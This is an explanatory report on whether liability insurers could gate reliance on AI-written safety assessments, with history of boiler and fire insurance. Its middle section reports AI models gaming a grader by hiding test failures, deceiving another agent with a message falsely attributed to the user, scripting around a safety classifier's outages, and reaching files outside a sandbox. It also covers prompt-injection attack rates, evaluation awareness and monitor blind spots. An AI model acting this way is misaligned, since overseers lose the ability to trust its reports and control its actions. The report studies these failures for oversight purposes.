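# Insurers as gatekeepers on reliance on AI-generated safety assessments

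## How can an insurer act as a gatekeeper for safety?

A liability insurer pays, up to an agreed sum, for harm that its customers cause to other people. Insurers lose money when their customers cause harm, so they have long tried to make them more careful, and in some trades nobody can operate without first satisfying an insurer. Boiler insurance, an old example, still comes with an inspection of the boiler.

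AI developers and their customers now use AI systems to help judge whether other AI systems are safe. If a wrong judgment leads to harm, an insurer may have to pay. Insurers therefore have a reason to ask how a policyholder reached its decision. They may also be able to change that decision, depending on some ordinary features of insurance and on a condition that not every insurance market meets.

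### What a liability policy does

The customer pays a premium, and in exchange the insurer pays for other people's injuries and damage and, typically, for the customer's legal defense. The policy doesn't cover the customer's own losses, as The Hartford, a US insurer, explains in its guide *What Is Liability Insurance?*. It doesn't cover deliberate harm either. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators set common standards, defines a premium as money charged for cover, "reflecting expectation of loss". The pure premium is the part that equals expected losses alone, before expenses, taxes and profit. If a customer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, the pure premium for covering all of it is $10,000.

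A few policy terms determine how much of a loss the insurer bears. The deductible is the first part of the loss, which the customer pays. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. For example, a general liability policy usually excludes claims over professional errors. A condition is something the customer must do to collect. Insurers often change a standard policy by attaching an endorsement, a form whose wording takes precedence over the main text.

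The underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. Behind the underwriter there is often a reinsurer, a company that sells insurance to insurers. An underwriter who wants to insure a risk may still have to decline it if no reinsurer will share it. Reinsurers matter for novel risks because an insurer can bear only as much risk as its capital allows, and losses that vary widely from year to year tie up more capital (Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and argues for a larger role for insurers.

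### What can go wrong

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A warehouse owner with full fire insurance may put off repairing the sprinklers. The effect grows with the policy limit, because a higher limit leaves less of the loss with the person who could have prevented it.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy cover at a price set for the average. If an insurer charges every AI developer the same premium, developers with the weakest testing pay less than their risk warrants, and careful developers have reason to leave.

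A company is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay the damages it may cause. A start-up with $5 million in assets loses the same $5 million whether it does $25 million of harm or $250 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent the larger accident. Insurance can help, although it makes moral hazard worse. An insurer that has promised to pay up to $25 million has a reason to prevent losses up to that amount, and it charges the start-up for the risk in advance.

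Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses on many policies at once. In 2024, for example, a single faulty software update from CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Trout puts the global cost of such disruptions in the tens of billions of dollars. A thousand companies with the same software flaw are much harder to insure than a thousand houses in different towns, which rarely burn in the same week.

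### The tools insurers use

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argued that insurers can reduce moral hazard, and sometimes regulate safety better than the government does. This is nearly the opposite of the usual economic view, which treats insurance as a cause of carelessness. The argument starts from two incentives. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can require it, cut the premium by more than the measure costs, and win customers from its rivals. Once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer also saves money on every covered loss that does not happen.

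*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) sorts what insurers do about risk into seven activities: pricing, underwriting, contract design, claims management, loss prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. The two lists overlap heavily, and the tools are easiest to understand in the order a customer meets them.

An insurer can first use price to encourage safety. If it charges customers less for taking a precaution, they can compare the discount with the precaution's cost and decide whether to take it. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, condensed from their article, Ben-Shahar and Logue liken this to a tax on risk. They prefer it in many cases to a uniform rule, because customers will adopt a precaution if it is cheap for them but not if it is very expensive. Their example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter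 that helps police recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so owners acting alone buy too few. Insurers, who cover many of those other cars, often took 20% off the premium for drivers who installed one.

To price this way, an insurer must tell good risks from bad, and often it can't do so precisely. Contract terms work without that knowledge. Baker and Swedloff describe deductibles and limits as ways to keep the customer's "skin in the game", deductibles for small losses and limits for large ones. Exclusions do the same for a whole class of harm, because the customer bears that risk alone and so has a strong reason to monitor it. Most general liability policies exclude harm that the customer expected or intended, and underwriters of large commercial risks sometimes write an exclusion aimed at one kind of claim.

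An insurer can also make cover conditional on specific conduct. Trout reports that cyber insurers have converged on requiring certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. In the strictest case, the underwriter looks at how the applicant runs its business and refuses to insure it at any price.

Insurers can inspect customers to check whether they do what they promised. Pollution underwriters send engineers to see how a landfill operator built the site and disposes of waste. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warning labels. Baker and Swedloff argue that insurers' advice is unusually credible because an insurer pays for the covered loss whether its advice was good or bad, while a client who follows a consultant's bad advice must prove negligence to recover anything.

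Even so, insurers inspect less than one might expect. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) offers a legal explanation. In most US states, an insurer that inspects for safety owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the inspection would protect, and they can sue it if it inspects badly. An insurer that doesn't inspect avoids this liability. Some states have passed laws that shield insurers from these suits, but most have not. On the same principle, an insurer that carelessly vetted an AI developer's safety testing might be liable to the people the product later hurt, for amounts beyond what the policy covers.

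After a loss, the insurer examines the claim and learns what went wrong. It commonly controls the legal defense and the settlement, at least for consumers and small businesses. It can also check the answers on the customer's application. Checking every applicant's answers would be expensive, so insurers tend to accept them at first and investigate only the customers who later claim. If a false answer affected the decision to insure or the price, the insurer can cancel the policy retroactively and pay nothing. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this as a cheap way to keep applicants honest, though they admit that an insurer could abuse it by asking vague questions. This tool would suit AI well. A developer that wrote on its application that a person checks every safety decision, and then quietly stopped the checks, would risk losing its cover when it made a claim.

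Insurers also act together. US car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they lobbied for airbags. Home insurers have lobbied for stronger building codes in response to climate risk, although *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) cautions that the home insurance market has been restructuring more quietly at the same time. Such research and lobbying make commercial sense for an insurer with a large market share. For example, a fire-resistant house also protects the house next door, which benefits an insurer that covers both.

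Insurers can do all of this, but how often they do, and whether the safety benefit outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates, is disputed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats either effect as capable of outweighing the other.

### The condition for gatekeeping

A gatekeeper is a third party that can stop an activity by withholding something the activity needs. For example, an accountant can refuse to certify a listed company's annual report. An insurer can act as a gatekeeper only if someone requires the customer to have insurance and the insurer is able to refuse it.

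The law can require insurance. Most US states forbid driving without liability insurance, and Logue calls insurers "gatekeepers" in such settings. Lenders can require it too. Few people can buy a house without a mortgage, and no mortgage is available without home insurance. Baker and Swedloff note that car loans made liability cover compulsory in practice for many drivers well before statutes did, because lenders required cover for the car itself and insurers sold the two together. US law usually doesn't require ordinary businesses to have cover, but The Hartford lists clients, landlords, vendors and government agencies among those that ask for proof of it. An investor could make the same demand of a start-up.

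If nothing requires a company to carry insurance, it can go uninsured when it dislikes an insurer's conditions. The insurer then avoids covering the company's losses but does nothing to reduce the risk.

An insurer can lose the power to refuse just as easily. A rival underwriter may accept the customer on softer terms. A legislature may set up a pool to cover people whom ordinary insurers have turned down. A large company may form a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, though Trout doubts that such a subsidiary is independent enough to check its parent. He thinks better of mutuals, which all their policyholders own jointly, so no single customer controls the board.

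Insurance for company directors and officers shows that an insurer can be free to refuse cover and still not act as a gatekeeper. This insurance pays for lawsuits by shareholders, and listed companies buy it routinely. Baker and Swedloff report that its sellers do not make cover depend on any commitment to prevent losses. They recount how two senior officials at one insurer prepared detailed safety recommendations for a customer, who promptly sent them back because it did not want the advice or a record of it in its files. Executives buy this cover with shareholders' money, and an insurer that interferes with them is less attractive to them.

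When insurers do refuse cover together, the effect can be drastic. After the September 11, 2001 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, they restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Bank loans often required that cover, so, by Trout's account, large construction projects and commercial aviation stopped until the US government provided subsidized insurance and reinsurance. The episode shows how much power insurers can gain when lenders require cover, and also that a government may not let them withhold it from a whole industry.

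### What the insurer would be guarding

An AI safety assessment is a judgment about whether a system is safe, made wholly or largely by an AI. For example, an AI might read the records of a new model's test runs and conclude that the model is fit for release. Reliance means acting on such an assessment without an independent human check of the same question. A false clearance is an assessment that a dangerous system is safe. The opposite error, a false alarm, delays a product but injures nobody, so a liability insurer ordinarily has nothing to pay. The insurer therefore has a financial interest in erring toward caution.

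Developers can give an AI's judgment more or less weight:

1. *The AI assists.* It gathers evidence or points out problems, and a human reviewer decides every case. There is no reliance so long as the reviewer really examines the question. A reviewer who signs whatever the AI drafted has kept the title and given up the job.
2. *A human samples the AI's verdicts.* The AI decides most cases, and people re-examine some of them. The developer relies on the AI for every case outside the sample.
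3. *The AI's verdict decides.* The developer releases whatever the AI clears.

A hypothetical developer, with invented figures, makes the stakes concrete. It ships 40 updates a year to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for customers with little supervision. Of these updates, 2% are seriously defective. A human panel reviews each one before release and misses 10% of the defects. Each defect that gets through costs $25 million in harm to other people. The expected loss per year is

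$$40 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 \times \$25\text{ million} = \$2\text{ million}.$$

The developer produces an average of 0.8 defective updates a year and releases 0.08 a year, or about one every twelve and a half years. A policy covering the whole loss with no deductible would have an annual pure premium of $2 million.

The developer now wants to replace the panel with an AI reviewer whose verdict decides whether an update is released. The number of updates, the share that are defective and the cost of each released defect would stay the same. Only the 10% figure would change, and the underwriter has to find out the new one.

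## Where do AI developers already rely on AI to judge safety?

An underwriter looking for that figure would probably start with a system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities, safety tests and remaining risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes system cards of 200 pages or more. They describe AI models repairing test software, running tests, scoring the results and commenting on the written report, though people still decide whether to release a model.

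### A model that helped debug its own tests

Anthropic writes in section 1.2.4.4 of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". Evaluation infrastructure is the software that gives a model its test tasks and records how it does, so a bug there can make a model look safer than it is.

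Anthropic also acknowledges that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the software that measures it, and that teams in a hurry "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It nevertheless judged that Opus 4.6 posed no significant risk of this kind. It thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

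That lack of evidence is less reassuring because Opus 4.6 had worked on the test software and analyzed the results, and a model that had tampered with its tests to hide bad goals would leave no evidence either. The argument is only partly circular, because outside organizations, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model. An underwriter would still want to know how strong the case is without the results that Opus 4.6 helped produce.

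People made the decision to release Opus 4.6. Specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, a separate team criticized the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what level of safeguards the model needed. Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, because it had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could rule this out. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do that job.

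Formally, the AI assisted people, who made the decisions. How much they relied on it depends on whether an engineer read each fix carefully before accepting it. Anthropic's warning about code that people don't understand suggests that engineers may not always do this.

### Audits that AI models run

Anthropic leaves much more of the judging to AI when it looks for bad behavior. Its automated behavioral audit, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains, works like this:

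1. Anthropic draws on about 1,300 descriptions of scenarios, most of which people wrote. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave unprompted, and ordinary work.
2. An investigator model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It can play the user, write the developer's instructions and invent the results of tools. It can also rewind and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the tools are real and run on an isolated computer.
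3. A separate judge model reads the session and scores the tested model's behavior on several dozen measures, such as deceiving the user or helping with fraud.

Two AI investigators each went through the list with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, for a total of about 2,600 sessions. One was Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had chosen not to release publicly. The other was a version of Opus 4.7 without its safeguards.

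Anthropic reviewed Opus 4.8's training in a similar way. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and used tools built on Opus 4.7 to summarize them and rate each summary for surprising or worrying behavior. Several researchers then looked through summaries and related transcripts. The review found that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.

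In both cases a human checks a sample of the AI's verdicts. Across the whole alignment assessment, experts spent over a hundred hours inspecting hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand. A hundred hours spread over the 2,600 audit sessions alone would allow just over two minutes for each, so for most sessions the AI's score is probably the only judgment of what happened.

These scores matter to how Anthropic describes its products. Anthropic called Opus 5, a later model, its most aligned to date on the audit.

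### One model reviews the report on another

Anthropic also has a model check the written assessment before publication. For Opus 4.7, it gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section to review. According to the part of the review quoted in the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, the draft disclosed the concerns that had received the most attention inside the company, and staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure".

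Anthropic repeated the exercise for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels and compare them with the draft. It called the draft broadly accurate but criticized one conclusion, that Opus 4.8's speculation about graders did not affect its outward behavior. Anthropic had reached that conclusion without testing specifically for a model gaming its training. The company agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

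Unless Anthropic told it not to, Mythos Preview in the same exercise found its own earlier review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one for Opus 4.8. Two reviews produced this way shouldn't count as independent opinions.

Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Mythos 5 judged the draft "accurate and unusually candid". Its reservations were about omissions, including two incidents that outside partners had observed and some known gaps in the audit. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe the two incidents, and that it considered both less worrying than one it did report.

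Anthropic calls these reviews experimental. They add little reliance on AI, since people still write the assessment and answer the criticism. The reviewer also checks only whether a report matches what the company's staff believe. If everyone at Anthropic had overlooked a danger, the Slack channels would contain nothing to contradict the draft.

### Checks that take effect immediately

Some products let an AI make safety decisions without waiting for a person. For example, Anthropic's auto mode includes a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that approves or blocks actions as a model tries to take them. This is a narrower judgment than whether a system is fit for release.

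Auto mode stopped some troubling behavior within Anthropic. In one case, after another AI agent refused to review code without a direct order from the user, Fable 5.1 started a new agent and sent it a message that falsely claimed to come from the user. Auto mode blocked the command. Auto mode's classifier can also be unavailable, and Anthropic reports that during one outage, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to get around future outages and saved it for reuse.

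The same card contains some of the best available figures on how often an automatic check fails. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing, attacked several Claude models with prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that a model will read. Anthropic's defense includes probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Gray Swan tried 200 attacks in each of 40 coding scenarios, with the probes off and then with them on. The last column below is the attack success rate with probes on divided by the rate with them off, which estimates the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probes let through.

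| Model (with extended reasoning) | Attacks that succeeded, probes off | Attacks that succeeded, probes on | Share still succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would have worked against Opus 5, but only about one-fifth of those that would have worked against Sonnet 5. An insurer therefore couldn't measure a check's error rate in one product and assume it holds in another. A product may also answer with a different model from the one it is named after. In the Fable 5.1 test, all the successful attacks reached Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety classifier diverts a request.

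The results also depend on the attacker. Gray Swan had optimized this attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and Anthropic considers the test much harsher than real conditions. In a separate test of browsing with auto mode on, none of the attackers' 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded.

### How AI assessors go wrong

The most direct evidence that Anthropic's largely automated assessments miss problems is its acknowledgement that external evaluators, rather than its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents. In one, a partner put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and gave it access to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated this incident low in severity. Separate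 incidents in cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

An assessor can also be too weak for the model it assesses. During the training of Mythos 5.1, people reviewing transcripts noticed that some computer-use exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords. Anthropic then audited the whole set and found that about half of the exercises encouraged cheating or left an easy way to cheat. It had used older, less capable models to check new exercises for such loopholes, and they could not find them all. It also hadn't rechecked old exercises after improving its methods. Anthropic has since given weaker models more computing time and better instructions, and they have found more of the loopholes. A developer that upgrades its product but keeps an older AI reviewer could be making the same mistake.

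Models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic showed Opus 4.8 a mix of audit sessions and real internal sessions and asked it to rate how likely each was to be artificial. The model easily told the fully simulated sessions from the real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that began with real work and ran on a real isolated computer. Anthropic calls the result concerning and suspects that AI-written text contains small clues that are hard to remove. If so, the problem comes partly from using an AI as the investigator.

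A model that detects when it is being tested and then behaves better than it would in use is more likely to be wrongly cleared as safe. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, according to a passage of the system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model's awareness of being tested is not yet distorting the results much.

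On rare occasions a model has tried to fool the AI that was judging it. In one internal session that Anthropic describes, an AI grader read the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's work log and told it to continue if tests were still failing. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script and reasoned that the grader was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and set out to print enough successful results to push the failures out of the grader's view. Opus 4.8 may have been right about the quality of its work, but the grader would have seen clean output even if it was wrong.

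Favoritism appears to be a smaller problem. Anthropic tests for it by checking whether a model rates a transcript more generously when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and a larger one for the older Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly lenient, the first model to be so since Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 rated the training transcripts of Opus 4.8, so those ratings may have been too generous.

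Models from one family may also share blind spots, which a test for favoritism would not reveal. In the Opus 4.8 audit, the two investigators generally agreed, and no significant comparison between models reversed when Anthropic switched investigators. This shows that the method is consistent, but because both investigators are Claude models, their agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with human experts on the same sessions would be. For an insurer, shared blind spots would also add to accumulation risk.

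Finally, some behavior is too rare for an audit to find, however good the judge. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 sessions, and an audit consists of 2,600 sessions drawn at random. The chance that the behavior never appears is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{2600} \approx 0.77.$$

A perfect judge would therefore see nothing wrong in about three audits out of four, yet a product with a million sessions a year would still produce about 100 dangerous ones. Anthropic designs many of its scenarios to provoke bad behavior, which should improve the odds of seeing it, though it is hard to know by how much. In its reply to Mythos 5, Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of investigations could characterize the rarest behaviors well.

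### What an underwriter can learn from a system card

An underwriter can learn who makes the release decision, which models judge safety, and where the developer thinks its own tests are weak. Anthropic, for example, says its audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and situations with several AI agents. A customer that plans to use Claude for either should expect the underwriter to ask about it.

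None of the figures above gives the share of dangerous systems that an AI reviewer would clear, which is what the underwriter set out to find. Measuring that share requires systems already known to be dangerous. Gray Swan's tests come close, but they cover individual attacks rather than decisions to release a product. Anthropic's monitors found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked, but that figure counts only the cases they caught and doesn't show how many they missed. If they catch half, the true rate is twice what they found.

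Published figures can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that Anthropic had mislabeled some results in earlier system cards as tests without extended reasoning, when the models had used it. Anthropic corrected the mistake in the September card. Public documents omit some information too, such as the two incidents that Anthropic could not describe without other parties' approval. An insurer might be able to obtain such details under a confidentiality agreement.

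System cards also focus on a model at its release, but many of an insurer's customers will be companies that build products on someone else's model. The hypothetical developer decides whether to release an update 40 times a year, and Anthropic's system cards don't cover those decisions. To learn how well the developer's AI reviewer performs, the underwriter would need the developer's records of which updates a person also examined and how often that person disagreed with the AI.

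## How did insurers come to enforce boiler and fire safety?

An underwriter who can't learn enough from an applicant's documents can send an inspector. American boiler insurers built their business on inspections from the 1860s, and fire insurers later tested electrical equipment and graded the fire protection of whole towns.

People who want insurers to play a larger part in AI safety often cite these cases. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, calls insurance "one of the most effective safety regulators the United States has". Boilers and buildings did become safer, but it is hard to say how much insurers contributed, because steel replaced iron, engineers improved their designs and states passed inspection laws during the same decades.

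### Why boilers exploded

A steam boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel until the steam is under enough pressure to drive an engine. If the metal cracks or corrodes, the vessel can burst with enough force to bring down the building around it. According to the historian Bartrip in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, eighteenth-century boilers rarely ran above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. In the early nineteenth century, engineers began to use pressures above 30 pounds, and many factory owners who bought the new boilers didn't understand them. A safety valve lets steam out before the pressure gets too high, but workers often put bricks on the valve to raise the pressure. One British factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers with at least four storeys of people working above him.

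In the United States, 170 boilers exploded in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) took these figures from an insurer's records. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, more than any other trade.

Boiler owners had little to fear from the courts. In Britain, an injured worker who sued usually had to prove that the employer was personally negligent, which was seldom possible in a large factory. A boiler-maker told Parliament in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". According to HSB, as the first American boiler insurer is now called, many American owners assumed that their boilers would explode and that they would lose a worker or two.

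### Inspection with a policy attached

Boiler inspection began in Britain without insurance. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of manufacturers near Manchester founded an association that employed inspectors. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The inspectors only gave advice, and the association lost nothing if a boiler they had inspected blew up.

The association's committee rejected insurance because it feared what economists now call moral hazard. But some manufacturers refused to join without cover, and others disliked paying for inspections by people who bore no financial responsibility. In 1859 a Manchester company began selling inspection and insurance together. Competition from insurers hurt the association so badly that in 1864 it began guaranteeing the boilers it inspected, which Bartrip calls insurance in all but name.

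The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, a different firm from The Hartford, brought the combination of inspection and insurance to the United States in 1866. Some of its founders had belonged to a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club. They saw the insurance as secondary to preventing accidents. It would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and would improve the inspections, since the company would have to pay for a defect its inspector missed.

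Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the industry's fiftieth anniversary, describes an early boiler policy. The policy set one amount of cover for each boiler and another for the machinery and buildings. The owner paid between 1% and 1.5% of the total each year, with a minimum of $30. For example, a plant might insure two boilers for $750 each and its machinery and buildings for $2,500. The annual premium on that $4,000 was $40 at a pressure of 80 pounds and $60 at the highest pressures.

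Hartford Steam Boiler had very little data when it set these rates. The English companies had only a few years of experience, and Fitch thinks Hartford's founders relied mostly on their own judgment. The average rate later fell below 1%. The early policies covered specified property, so they weren't quite liability insurance. Boiler insurers began routinely adding the owner's liability for deaths and injuries only later.

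The company's inspectors could do an external examination of a boiler while it was running, but it had to be shut down for an internal one. The company counted 332 boilers examined in February, with 261 external examinations and 84 internal ones, in a monthly report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. Inspectors tested another 18 with water pressure. At most about a quarter of the boilers had an internal examination that month.

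By 1915 the work had grown greatly. Fitch reprints a table of 178,992 defects that inspectors found that year, 22,077 of which they considered dangerous. Defective tubes accounted for 6,683 of the dangerous defects, more than any other type. Inspectors also found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Over ten years they recorded about 1.7 million defects and rated 11% of them dangerous. Nobody knows how many of those would have caused an explosion, but the inspections gave owners useful information about their boilers.

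Boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection. Agents' commissions and office costs came out of the rest, so a profitable insurer must have spent well under half on claims for explosions. Fitch argues that the inspections paid for themselves, and that an insurer that cut spending on them risked a much larger increase in its losses.

### From company rules to state law

Hartford Steam Boiler also wrote specifications for designing, building and maintaining boilers. These "Hartford Standards" took some time to become the norm, although *The history of HSB*, by the reinsurer Munich Re, which now owns the company, says it happened quickly. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the standards to 1888, when the company was already 22 years old. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association then adopted them under another name, but no owner had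 to follow them.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. C. E. Roberts, a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, found no sign that anyone had handled the boiler carelessly. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes him blaming "a defect that was impossible to discover". If he was right, better inspection would not have prevented the explosion, though better construction rules might have.

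Massachusetts passed a law on the operation and inspection of boilers in 1907, despite manufacturers' complaints about "needless government interference". A board of five men wrote the technical rules. Other states needed rules too, so in 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to write a uniform code. By ASME's account, the committee's chairman had served on the Massachusetts board, and its members came from manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies. ASME published the first edition, a book of 114 small pages, in 1915. Most states later made the code part of their law, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

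The states also had to agree on who could inspect. In 1919 Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, and six colleagues from other jurisdictions founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The National Board still quotes his summary of its aims: "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

Today most states and cities regulate boiler inspection, and many states accept a report from a qualified insurance inspector in place of a visit from a public one. Cincinnati Financial, a US insurer, tells customers with equipment cover that their insurer may inspect their boilers at no charge. The person who decides whether a boiler passes a required inspection may therefore work for the owner's insurer. Hartford Steam Boiler had no such power in 1866, when an owner who disliked its advice could cancel the policy and keep running the boiler.

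### Fire insurance for mills, appliances and towns

New England mill owners had linked fire insurance to safety even earlier. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a textile manufacturer in Rhode Island, asked for a lower premium because he had built his mill to resist fire, but his insurer refused. Allen and other owners then formed a mutual insurer, and more of these "factory mutuals" followed. They inspected mills, turned away bad risks and refunded any premiums left over after paying claims. Later in the century they pressed their members to install automatic sprinklers.

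A mutual insurer's members pay for one another's fires, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. This worked well for mills that resembled one another and whose owners understood the danger. It is hard to tell how many fires the mutuals prevented, because they chose to insure safer mills, which would have burned less often under any insurer.

Electricity brought a hazard that insurers didn't yet understand. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to study it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). UL wrote safety standards for electrical and fire equipment, tested products against them and certified the ones that passed. Insurers, shops and wholesale buyers came to look for its mark, which gave manufacturers a reason to submit their products even though no law required it. Trout, who works for an AI insurer,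 and his co-authors want the insurance industry to do something similar for AI agents.

Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) in 1896. It writes model codes, including the electrical code that US states use. A model code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. Adoption can make UL's standards binding indirectly, because the electrical code requires certain products to be certified by UL or another approved organization. UL no longer depends on insurers for money.

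Insurers then found a way to influence local governments. In 1915 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, issued a schedule for grading towns on their fire protection. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies US insurers with data and standard policy forms, uses a descendant of it today. The office gives each community between 0 and 105.5 points, depending on how well its services meet standards such as the NFPA's:

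| What the office grades | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Fire department, including equipment, staffing and training | 50 |
| Water supply | 40 |
| Emergency communications | 10 |
| Fire prevention, safety education and investigation | 5.5 |

The office converts the total into a class from 1 (the best) to 10, which property insurers use when setting prices. If a better class would save the owners of 10,000 buildings $50 a year each, the town council could compare that $500,000 a year with the cost of a new water main. But the town pays for the main while the savings go to property owners, who may never learn why their premiums fell, so the council has less incentive to build it than these figures suggest.

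A parallel schedule grades building codes. The office collects more than 1,200 pieces of information about how well a community updates and enforces its code. Enforcement is worth grading separately because a strict code does little good if nobody inspects the buildings. Through both schedules, insurers reward a town for inspecting buildings and preparing its fire department, which costs insurers far less than inspecting every house themselves.

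### How much of the improvement did insurers cause?

Fitch, who was in a good position to know, reports that inspection reduced the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. But a loss ratio covers only insured boilers, and it can also fall because an insurer raises prices or picks better customers. A better test of inspection would compare insured boilers with similar uninsured ones over the same years.

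Britain offers the closest thing to such a test, and it isn't very flattering to insurers. The following yearly averages come from totals that Bartrip gives:

| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–1849 | 10 | 21 |
| 1850–1859 | 25 | 49 |
| 1860–1869 | 48 | 71 |
| 1878–1885 | 41 | 41 |

The Manchester association began its inspections in 1855 and insurers followed in 1859, yet deaths kept rising through the 1860s. Better record-keeping and the spread of steam power explain some of the increase, although deaths grew faster than the horsepower of Britain's stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869. Deaths fell from about 1870, even as factories installed many more boilers.

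Bartrip finds the fall difficult to explain and lists several possible causes. Mild steel, which is stronger than wrought iron, came into use from 1865. Manufacturers braced the flat ends of boilers better and began to rivet them by machine. Doctors may have saved more of the injured, and managers and workers may have become more careful. From 1880 a new law made it easier for injured workers to recover damages from employers. Private inspection is also on his list, but no one has separated its effect from those of the other causes.

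He is blunter about inspection before then, writing that it "was never effective in controlling explosions". He doesn't blame the inspectors, who had good safety records but whom most owners never hired. An insurance executive estimated in 1870 that fewer than 20,000 boilers had independent inspection, when Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000. The owners who paid for it were said to be careful people who looked after their boilers anyway. This is the reverse of adverse selection, and it makes an insurer's record look better than its inspections deserve.

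Even insured boiler owners could ignore the inspector. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told Parliament that his firm had no power to condemn a boiler and could only decline to renew the policy. He knew of owners who had kept using boilers that his firm had rejected, sometimes with disastrous results. Other owners would not stop production for an internal examination, so the insurer had to either drop them or inspect only the outside of the boiler.

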